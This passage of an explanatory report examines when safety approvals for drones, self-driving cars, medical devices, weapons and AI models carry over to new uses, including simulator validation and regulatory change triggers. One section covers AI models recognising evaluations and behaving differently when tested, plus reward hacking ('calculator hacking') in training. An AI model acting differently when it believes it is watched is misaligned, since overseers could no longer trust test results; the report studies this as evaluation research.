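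| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The car meets the summer target only in the first and last rows, so confidence after this record is 84.7%. The lowest confidence over all priors can't be higher than that, so 89.9% is too high. With no winter scenarios, the same prior gives 82.7%, so 84.4% is also too high. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is more plausible. The formula of Salako and colleagues has a worst case of the same form as the table, and it makes 1,000 winter scenarios equivalent to about 160 summer ones. The 2026 paper omits its proof, so a reader can't tell whether the calculation used a further assumption.

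### Why more old evidence stops helping

Under the three stated beliefs, confidence doesn't level off as the winter record grows. With the prior in the table and 200 clean summer scenarios, it changes as follows:

| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |

The first clean winter scenario lowers confidence because it rules out the car that always fails in winter but does well in summer. The later fall is due to the car that never fails in winter but misses the summer target. That car becomes more likely, compared with the others, as the clean winter record gets longer.

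Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which an extremely good winter record counts against the system in summer. They point out that the stated beliefs don't exclude this prior, and that an assessor who finds it absurd should say what else they believe. It may not be entirely absurd for a learned system, because a developer could tune a model so closely to one city in winter that it is nearly perfect there and worse elsewhere.

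*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) replaces the third belief with a stronger one, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 90% sure that the car does no worse in summer, whatever its winter failure rate is. Even a car that never fails in winter could then have at most a 10% chance of doing worse in summer. Confidence now rises with the winter record and approaches a limit, which is 91.5% with 200 failure-free summer scenarios.

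It levels off because winter driving gives evidence only about whether the car is safe in winter. After enough of it, the assessor is almost sure that the car is safe in winter, but the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse remains, and only summer driving can reduce that doubt. Even under this stronger belief, some priors give only about 87.5% after 1,000 winter scenarios, so the belief doesn't explain the reported 89.9% either.

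The choice of belief greatly affects how many summer scenarios the owner needs. To reach 95% confidence from the summer record alone, the owner would need about 1,730 clean summer scenarios. This is fewer than the 2,995 given by the usual formula because the assessor started out 80% confident. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios replaces 120 of the summer ones, so the owner still needs about 1,610. Under unconditional improvement, an unlimited winter record would reduce the number to about 830. Because the two beliefs sound nearly the same, an authority should ask an applicant exactly which one the evidence supports.

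### Where the 90% comes from

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base the 90% on a drop in the share of adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. They give no formula for deriving 90% from these two shares, but they hope eventually to derive it from the measure of test-suite representativeness that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Khastgir helped develop in 2025.

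Fewer adverse scenarios in summer mean fewer failures overall only if the car handles ordinary scenarios as well as it did in winter. Suppose, with invented figures, that in winter it fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones, or 2.3 in 10,000 overall. At the same rates, it would fail in 1.8 in 10,000 summer scenarios, because fewer of them are adverse. But ordinary summer traffic might include many more cyclists, whom the car tends to overlook. If it fails in 3 in 10,000 ordinary summer scenarios, the overall rate is 3.6 in 10,000, about 60% higher than in winter despite the better weather. People choose the adverse categories based on what is hard for human drivers, and a learned system may have different weaknesses.

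Some other grounds for the claim are stronger. Salako and colleagues discuss a protection system with an added independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. In principle, the new system fails only in some of the cases where the old one would have, however good the old one was. Another example is a test environment that deliberately presents the hardest kinds of demand more often than real use does. This ground holds only if the developers have correctly identified which demands are hard and each kind is equally hard in testing and in real use.

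For such changes, Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the remaining doubt from history, for instance by counting how often past bug fixes made a system worse. An applicant who wants to move a learned system could count how often similar systems did worse after similar moves. The aircraft detector that lost accuracy in Northern California and the sepsis model whose results varied widely between hospitals suggest that 90% confidence that the new use is no worse would often be hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practical case in which anyone had put a number on such a belief, so there is little experience to show whether assessors' numbers are reliable.

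The 2026 method also requires the system to stay the same while its environment changes, and extending it to software updates is left to future work. It doesn't cover records that contain failures. An owner could use it for fatal crashes if their fleet has had none, but not for minor collisions, which every large fleet has had. Like the formula for a failure-free record, the method assumes that scenarios are independent.

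### Chains of equivalent medical devices

US medical device law applies the claim on the largest scale. *Beyond the 510(k)* reports that the FDA has cleared or approved more than 155,000 devices since 1976, about 99% of them through a route called 510(k). *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the applicant must show that the device is at least as safe and effective as a predicate, a comparable device already legally on the market. Applicants can often do this without a new clinical trial.

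A predicate may have entered the market because it resembled an earlier device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. These devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had also come through 510(k). Fifty of the predicates did not use AI. A conventional device's record may help show that the measurement is useful to doctors, but it can't show which patients a learned model will get wrong.

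*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* studied products for intensive care. Many differed from their predicates only in details such as the patients covered or the input data. But three products, including software that checks the position of a breathing tube, had predicates intended for different medical conditions, parts of the body and types of image. Comparing these products with their predicates involves a change of mission as well as a change of device.

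Small differences can also add up over several clearances. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that the lack of clear definitions for "intended use" and "indications for use" has, over time, let significantly altered and even novel devices pass as equivalent to established ones. It also warns that a new device may inherit the flaws of an unsafe or ineffective predicate. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate. That figure covers medical devices in general, and a newer device may not share the fault that led to the recall, so it doesn't show how many AI devices are unsafe.

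Even if each device in a chain is approved as no worse than the one before, the last can be worse than the first. Reviewers cannot be certain that each comparison is correct. With 90% confidence in each of five independent comparisons, the chance that all five are correct is only about 59%. Reviewers may also accept a slightly worse device as equivalent. If the first device finds 95% of tumours and each of its five successors finds two percentage points fewer than the one before, the last finds 85%. A regulator can limit this drift by comparing each new device with the one that doctors originally tested on patients, as well as with its immediate predicate.

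## Simulated and staged tests

A test can match the intended use in task, conditions, operators and length but still differ from it because the test is simulated or staged. Simulated wind may not push a drone the way real wind does. A volunteer who hides a van for an afternoon has less at stake than a smuggler, and an AI model may detect that the person asking for help is not a real customer. In each case, the applicant may be unable to rely on the sixth premise of the transfer argument, that the system and any opponent behave in use as they did in the tests.

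### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines three steps for approving a simulator. Verification determines whether the simulator matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

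Suppose the rescue drone's developer has a simulator that estimates the battery reserve. To verify it, engineers check that the program applies their wind formula correctly. To validate it, they fly the real drone in measured winds and compare its battery use with the simulator's prediction. The simulator could pass the first check and fail the second if the formula leaves out gusts around trees. If it passes both, an authority might accredit it for estimating battery reserves over woodland.

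No simulator copies everything, so engineers validate each one only for stated uses. A simulator that predicts battery life well may draw trees too crudely to test the detection software. Simulators therefore have the same transfer problem as the systems they imitate. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), a companion to the Pentagon's manual on AI testing, forbids accrediting a simulator until testers have validated it for the intended evaluation and part of the system's operating range. They must also review any earlier validation to see whether it applies to the new use.

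The manual forbids validating a simulator with the data used to create, fit or train it. A developer who adjusts the wind formula until it reproduces ten flights has shown only that it can reproduce those ten. Where live data are missing, testers must report the simulator's limitations along with its results, and the missing data may rule out accreditation. Testers may sometimes extrapolate from physical laws if they quantify the uncertainty. The mountain rescue service could estimate battery life in the cold this way, but not how a neural network will respond to a half-buried jacket, because no physical law predicts that.

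Running more simulations reduces only part of the uncertainty. The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic errors, which don't. With a million simulated flights, testers can estimate the failure rate in the simulator almost exactly, but they have to compare simulated and real results to learn how far it is from the real failure rate.

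### A self-driving car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and track tests of a car that ran Apollo, an open-source driving program. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied the pedestrian's timing over 1,294 simulated cases. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

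They then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. The intervals in the table are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from their counts.

| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (63%) | 24% to 91% |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (7%) | 0.2% to 32% |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases. One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision, after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, so it makes sense to use a simulator to choose which tests to run there.

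Using the simulator's 2% as an estimate of the real failure rate would be harder to defend. If the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, the real rate would be 0.02 × 63% + 0.98 × 7%, or about 8%. Most of that comes from cases that were safe in the simulator, because there are so many more of them. The 8% is probably too high, since Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose cases close to the failures for ten of the 15 runs. But testers who take only simulated failures to the track can't estimate the risk from cases that were safe in the simulator.

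In the one unsafe run among the "safe" cases, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. In two other runs of the same case, it stayed about as far away as predicted. Another case gave distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, so a single run on the track is not a reliable check either. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. They tested one scenario with software from early 2019, and newer simulators may do better.

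### A search-and-rescue drone in the field

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a real search-and-rescue drone system. The researchers ran 11,160 simulated tests of what happens when a person or a safety function interrupts an automatic flight. Seventy-seven runs failed, and the researchers reduced them to 11 distinct cases. Three of these were false alarms caused by an error in the pass-or-fail rules.

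The researchers tried six of the others on a physical drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched back and forth between two flight modes and nearly crashed before the pilot took over. The two that didn't recur both involved geofences, the virtual boundaries that keep a drone inside a permitted area. The real geofence also behaved inconsistently, and the drone often breached it earlier than the researchers expected. An authority should therefore give little weight to this simulator's geofence results, even when they are favorable.

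Over 18 months, the drone's developers had found only one of these faults through ordinary testing, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The choice of what to simulate evidently mattered more than the amount of simulation. However, the field flights repeated only failures found in the simulator, so they can't show which failures the simulator missed. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a failure of this kind, a take-off fault that appeared in about one in seven of a drone system's real take-offs but never in the simulator. A fault that common has only about a 1% chance of staying hidden for 30 take-offs, so chance is unlikely to explain why it never appeared in simulation. The simulator presumably lacked whatever caused the fault, so a longer failure-free record there would not have been evidence that the fault was absent.

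### Combining real and simulated results

Simulators can be very good at ranking systems. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six robot control programs in 90 matched sessions each. A video-generation model predicted what each robot would do, and a language model judged from the video whether it succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, but its simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones.

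A small offset like that can matter a great deal to an authority, even though it hardly matters to a developer choosing the best program. Suppose three robots succeed in 90%, 94% and 98% of real trials, and a simulator adds two points to each. The correlation is perfect and the ranking is right, but the simulator shows no failures for the best robot, which fails in one of every 50 real trials.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for the offset by running some trials both ways. In its simplest form, their estimate is

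real success rate ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose rescuers stage 60 searches, each for one person, and reproduce them all in a simulator. The real drone finds the person in 54 searches and the simulated drone in 57, a difference of five percentage points. In another 2,000 simulated searches drawn from the same mix of conditions, the drone finds 94% of the people. Subtracting five points gives an estimate of 89% for the real drone. The extra simulations make the 94% precise, but the correction still depends on only 60 staged searches.

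Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials in each experiment. How much it helped depended on how well the simulator predicted individual trials:

| Correlation between paired real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | over 25% |
| 0.59 | over 20% |
| −0.05 | none |

The method saves trials only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the two vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. An applicant can measure the correlation in the first few dozen paired trials, before running thousands of simulations.

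Needing a quarter fewer real trials is useful for estimating a success rate of around 90%, but it doesn't help much with rare failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 trials, 60 paired trials will almost certainly contain no real failure, so they can't show whether the simulator produces failures too often or too rarely.

Test programmes usually have more than two sources of evidence. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024), a concept paper, defines fidelity as how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. Its example is software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, which testers might try on blurred footage, a cheap drone's camera and a better camera. The paper recommends that testers document the fidelity of each result and establish how the results relate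 to one another before combining them. It gives no figures on how well this works.

Their proposal is also hard to carry out because contractors often keep their development data private. Seif and colleagues suggest that contractors share summaries instead, such as a map of where in the image the software misses objects. Such summaries can help testers decide what to try next, but they can't replace paired trials, which require the result of each case.

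### Opponents who adapt

Smugglers will use more nets if nets work against a drone, whereas the frequency of fog doesn't depend on how well the drone sees through it. Suppose the border police's drone misses 10% of uncovered vehicles and 60% of vehicles under nets. If 5% of the vehicles in the tests had nets, the overall miss rate is 12.5%. If 80% of smugglers use nets a year later, the miss rate rises to 50%, even though the drone detects each kind of vehicle as well as it did before.

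Reweighting can produce the second figure only once somebody knows what share of smugglers use nets. That share depends on the drone's weaknesses and on how quickly smugglers learn about them. For this kind of use, the miss rate against the most effective tactic an opponent could easily adopt is more informative than the average miss rate in the tests. The effort a tactic takes also matters, since few smugglers would spend three hours burying a van, however well it worked.

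An opponent may also find a tactic that no tester listed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program did not play Go well by ordinary standards, but it led KataGo into positions where KataGo blundered, and human experts could learn to do the same. KataGo's developers could have collected any number of wins against strong players without discovering this weakness, and training KataGo against the attack did not remove it.

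Testers can look for such weaknesses by letting an opposing team choose its own tactics during the test. If the team beats the system, it has found a real and specific weakness for the developer to fix. The test can also show how quickly the opponent learns. For example, a team might spend ten days hiding ten vehicles a day from the police drone, which finds nine on the first day and four on the last. The ten-day average would understate the drone's performance against a naive smuggler and overstate it against an experienced one. If the number of vehicles found was still falling on the last day, the test was too short to show where it would level off.

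A free-play test can't measure how often the system will fail in use. An opposing team that discovers a good trick repeats it, so its attempts aren't independent trials, and real opponents may discover the trick later or never. If the team fails to beat the system, the system may be strong, or the team may have lacked time, skill or motivation. The team may also have unusual advantages, for instance if the developer has shown it how the software works.

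Test organisers may be tempted to restrict an opponent who does too well. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side and sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and limited his side's later actions. The rest of the game therefore tested the American side against a partly scripted opponent. An authority receiving free-play test results should ask which tactics the rules excluded and whether anyone changed the rules during the test.

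Simulated opponents are also hard to validate. Under *DoD Instruction 5000.61*, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Its analysts can compare the simulation with what those forces have and do today, but can only estimate how those forces would respond to a weapon they have never faced.

### AI models that recognise tests

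Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers measure it in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models transcripts of both and asked which was which. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

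Some of this may come from the models recognizing writing style. All the models rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model that produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations. Questions that worked well on one model could also do little better than chance on another. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

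Researchers can also count how often a model mentions testing without being asked. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one model was more aware than the other.

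Such counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an area under the curve above 0.7. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable.

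### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts test results only if the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested and holds that belief more often in tests than in real use. For example, a hypothetical model might give a harmful answer once in 1,000 cases when it believes it is being tested, and once in 100 otherwise.

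| Setting | Share of cases in which it believes it is in a test | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 80% | 2.8 |
| Real use | 5% | 9.6 |

The tests underestimate the harm by a factor of more than three. If the model behaved the same whether or not it classified a situation as a test, the two rates would be equal, even if it recognised every test.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the settings apart when asked. They treat whether a model considers the question unprompted, and acts on the answer, as a separate matter that nobody yet knows how to measure well. They cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments are evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, but not that the effect is the same size in every model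 or test.

A model that detects a test might behave better because someone appears to be watching, or worse because its actions appear to have no consequences. An authority therefore can't treat a test result as a cautious estimate just because the model detected the test.

One way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the model behaves the same in both, recognition is less of a worry for that task, at least if the model really doesn't recognise the second version as a test. This is better than comparing the cases where the model mentioned a test with those where it didn't. Models may mention tests mostly in the strangest scenarios, which could provoke different behaviour anyway, and they will sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

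For some tasks, testers may not be able to remove the signs that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the test environment from cues in the task itself. Testers can fix an unrealistic file name. But if they ask a model to do something very high-stakes that nobody currently uses such models for, the task itself could still indicate to the model that it is being tested, however realistic the details are. This is a problem for transferring an approval to a higher consequence class, where realistic tests matter most.

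### Tests built from real use

Developers can avoid many of these cues by starting with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

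The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. With this method, the new models' awareness of testing was close to the level in real use and much lower than in traditional tests. Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the categories that could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

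However, for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their method was more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption gave the better forecast for nine of the 20 categories. Their method was more useful for rates that changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, a way of earning a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The prompts came from real conversations and were not the main cause of the error, but the tools the model could call were simulated. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the working environment, including its tools, their largest error would have been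 about 2.5-fold.

The method also covers only part of real use, because the data exclude business customers, programming agents, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, so it offers little reassurance about misbehaviour much rarer than that.

A more basic limitation for transferring an approval is that an owner who wants to give an existing model a new job has no old conversations from that job. Williams and colleagues keep the use the same and change the model. The owner may, however, have records of people doing the job. A firm that wants an agent to answer complaints could run it on last year's complaints without sending the replies. This would show how the agent handles the first message, but not how customers would respond to its reply.

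Other developers have begun to check their tests against real use in a simpler way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions testing in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes pointed out the jailbreak attempt, which may also be a useful response to a real attacker. Counts of such remarks should therefore separate those about being tested from those about being attacked.

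### Tests that were not isolated

Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that several evaluations they had believed to be isolated had affected real systems. Any comparison with the intended use depends on the written description of the test environment, which was false in those cases. A model that assumed its environment was not real would have been wrong, as would a tester who recorded the model's actions as harmless.

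An authority should therefore ask for evidence that a test was isolated, as it would for any other claim about test conditions. Someone outside the test team could check beforehand what the environment connects to, and afterwards compare the records with what the team expected. If the team's description of the environment was wrong, the results may still be informative, but they apply to the environment in which the system actually operated.

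## Changes that reopen an approval

A material change is a change to a system or its use large enough that an earlier approval no longer covers it. Developers change software constantly, and most changes aren't material, so an authority that reviewed every one would spend most of its time confirming old results. But if it reviewed too few, it would leave approvals in force for systems that nobody had tested since they changed.

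In principle, whether a change is material depends on the margin by which the old evidence showed that the system met its requirements. Suppose an authority tolerates one failure in 100 flights, and tests show that a drone almost certainly fails less than once in 500. A new propeller that might double the failure rate would not be material, because the worst plausible rate would still be one in 250. If the authority tolerated only one failure in 300, the same propeller would be material. Actual rules rarely refer to such margins. They list kinds of change, or use words such as "substantial", and leave someone to judge whether a particular change qualifies.

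### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoDD 3000.09, comes close to listing the parts of an intended use. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside that approval:

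- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from opponents

The list does not include the operator's role. A weapon that gains the ability to select and engage its own targets needs a review, because it has become autonomous. But if one operator supervises twelve autonomous weapons instead of one, nothing on the list has changed, although the operator will probably catch fewer errors. The list also does not cover greater potential harm unless it comes with new targets or surroundings.

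The directive doesn't define "substantially". The military service or agency that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. If asked, a working group advises on whether a review is necessary. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
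- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The exemption for base defence seems to cover a Patriot battery that intercepts missiles, even though Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review, and the owner must document why the exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for a purpose the exemption doesn't cover, even if nobody has modified the weapon.

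The directive also has rules for testing smaller changes. After the first operational tests, testers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features. They look for new operating states and test the system's behaviour in each. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. A gun turret might have the states "tracking", "waiting for the operator" and "firing". An update that let it go straight from tracking to firing would add no new state but would remove the operator's decision. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to detect this way, because the network can recognise different objects while every state and transition stays the same.

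These rules may soon change. The directive dates from 2012, and as of March 2026 its latest revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. At that time it was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

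The order doesn't settle whether the new triggers will be stricter or looser. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would affect what counts as a modification, because if only the drone that strikes is the weapon, its owner could argue that a new target-selection program running on a distant server leaves the weapon unchanged.

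### The counter-drone memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the use of weapons against small drones. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), which reproduces the department's announcement, approving officials must use relevant earlier approvals, test data and safety measures to speed up "comparable decisions". The services also may not repeat a safety review that a weapon has already passed if its configuration and use case are unchanged, except where "a material change creates a new risk".

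ExecutiveGov reports that the duty to reuse evidence extends across the services and to other federal agencies, and covers individual components and test results as well as whole systems. The duty applies where commanders face the same threat. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a joint task force will store technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. This shared record could improve on separate reviews by each service if it also includes the conditions of each test.

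If ten similar bases buy the same jammer with the same settings, there is little reason to review its safety ten times. The rule is harder to apply when the bases differ. Suppose the services tested the jammer at a desert base and now want it at a base next to a hospital, where it might interfere with medical equipment. The system and configuration are the same, but whether the use case is the same depends on the wording of the paperwork. "Protecting a base from small drones" covers both sites. If the description also included "with no civilian receivers within five kilometres", the hospital site would clearly be a new use case.

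The rule also requires a repeat review only after someone recognises a new risk, but a large part of a safety review's purpose is to find risks that nobody has recognised. Officials have an incentive not to look too hard for new risks, because anyone who denies a request must explain the decision in writing to the task force, while the announcement describes no similar duty for an official who approves a request on old evidence.

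Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected copy removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. It also drops a line about that deputy's help in coordinating a fielding review. None of the reported corrections affects the rule on repeated safety reviews.

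The exemptions in DoDD 3000.09 make that rule more important. Many counter-drone weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision or use only jamming, so they probably don't need senior review. That leaves the safety review as one of the few points where someone might ask whether a new site differs from the old one.

### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU AI Act, which excludes military systems, regulates high-risk AI such as software that sorts job applications. Once its duties for these systems apply, a provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it does at least one of two things:

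- it affects the system's compliance with requirements such as accuracy and human oversight
- it changes the intended purpose

The Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use that the provider specified, so a new environment can count as a change of purpose. It is less likely to count if the provider described those conditions vaguely, as with the jammer's use case. For many kinds of high-risk system, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

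A customer can also take on the duties of a provider, for example by using a general-purpose AI system that was not previously high-risk to sort job applications. This rule covers the transfer of a language model to a more consequential mission, a case the Pentagon's test manual leaves out.

### Medical devices with planned changes

US medical device makers must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. The maker decides whether a change qualifies and documents its reasoning. This process works poorly for software that its developer wants to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance.

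The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria for success
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A new version that follows the plan and passes the tests needs no new submission. For example, a plan for retinal software might let the maker retrain the software for new cameras, provided each version still finds at least 95% of severe cases on every camera. The plan generally could not extend the software to a different eye disease, because it must stay within its intended use.

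These plans settle in advance what evidence a change requires, which is better than arguing about it after the maker has invested in the change. But a fixed test loses value if the maker can keep trying. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the maker tries 20 such versions with independent results, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An authority should therefore ask for the results of failed versions and, from time to time, for fresh test data.

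### Driving permits and vehicle approvals

California ties its permits for driverless cars to an operational design domain, the area and conditions in which the cars may drive themselves. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company must get the department's approval before taking its deployed cars beyond the approved area or conditions. In November 2025, the department approved a much larger area for Waymo. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

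A geographic boundary is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a car has left San Francisco. It is a less reliable guide to whether driving conditions have changed. A new motorway bridge inside the original area might be harder for the car than a quiet suburb just outside it.

Under the UN's vehicle regulations, which many countries outside the United States apply, a government authority approves a type of vehicle. The manufacturer must notify the authority of modifications to that type, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The authority therefore learns of modifications that the manufacturer considers harmless, provided the manufacturer recognises that they affect the approved type. The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving also requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe in its design domain),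 an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports on the system's performance in service.

### Comparing the triggers

The table shows which changes to the intended use can reopen an approval under each set of rules.

| Rules | Mission | Environment | Autonomy level | Consequence class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | Yes, including targets | Yes | When a weapon becomes autonomous | Not by itself |
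| Counter-drone memorandum | If it changes the use case | If the use case specifies it | If the configuration or use case specifies it | If a material change creates a new risk |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as intended purpose | If the provider specified it | If it affects compliance, for instance on human oversight | When a new purpose makes the system high-risk |
| US medical devices | Yes, as intended use | If it involves a device change that could affect safety | If it involves such a change | If it involves such a change |
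| California driving permits | Separate permission to charge passengers | Yes, as design domain | Yes, separate permits | Not by itself |
| UN vehicle approvals | If it modifies the approved type | Yes, as design domain | If it modifies the approved type | Not by itself |

Consequence class is the column these rules cover least well. The ski resort wants to make the drone the only means of finding avalanche victims. If the resort already had approval to fly it over snow alongside a search team and then stopped sending the team, most of these rules would give an authority no clear reason to review the approval.

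The rules also differ in who makes the first judgement and what happens next.

| Rules | Who first judges whether the change matters | Evidence required if it does |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | The service or agency that owns the weapon | Realistic tests including opponents' actions, a legal review, operator training and a monitoring plan |
| Counter-drone memorandum | The services, coordinated by the task force | A new weapons safety review |
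| EU AI Act | The provider | A new conformity assessment |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer | A new submission, or the tests in an approved plan |
| California driving permits | The company, within limits set by the permit | An application that covers the new domain |
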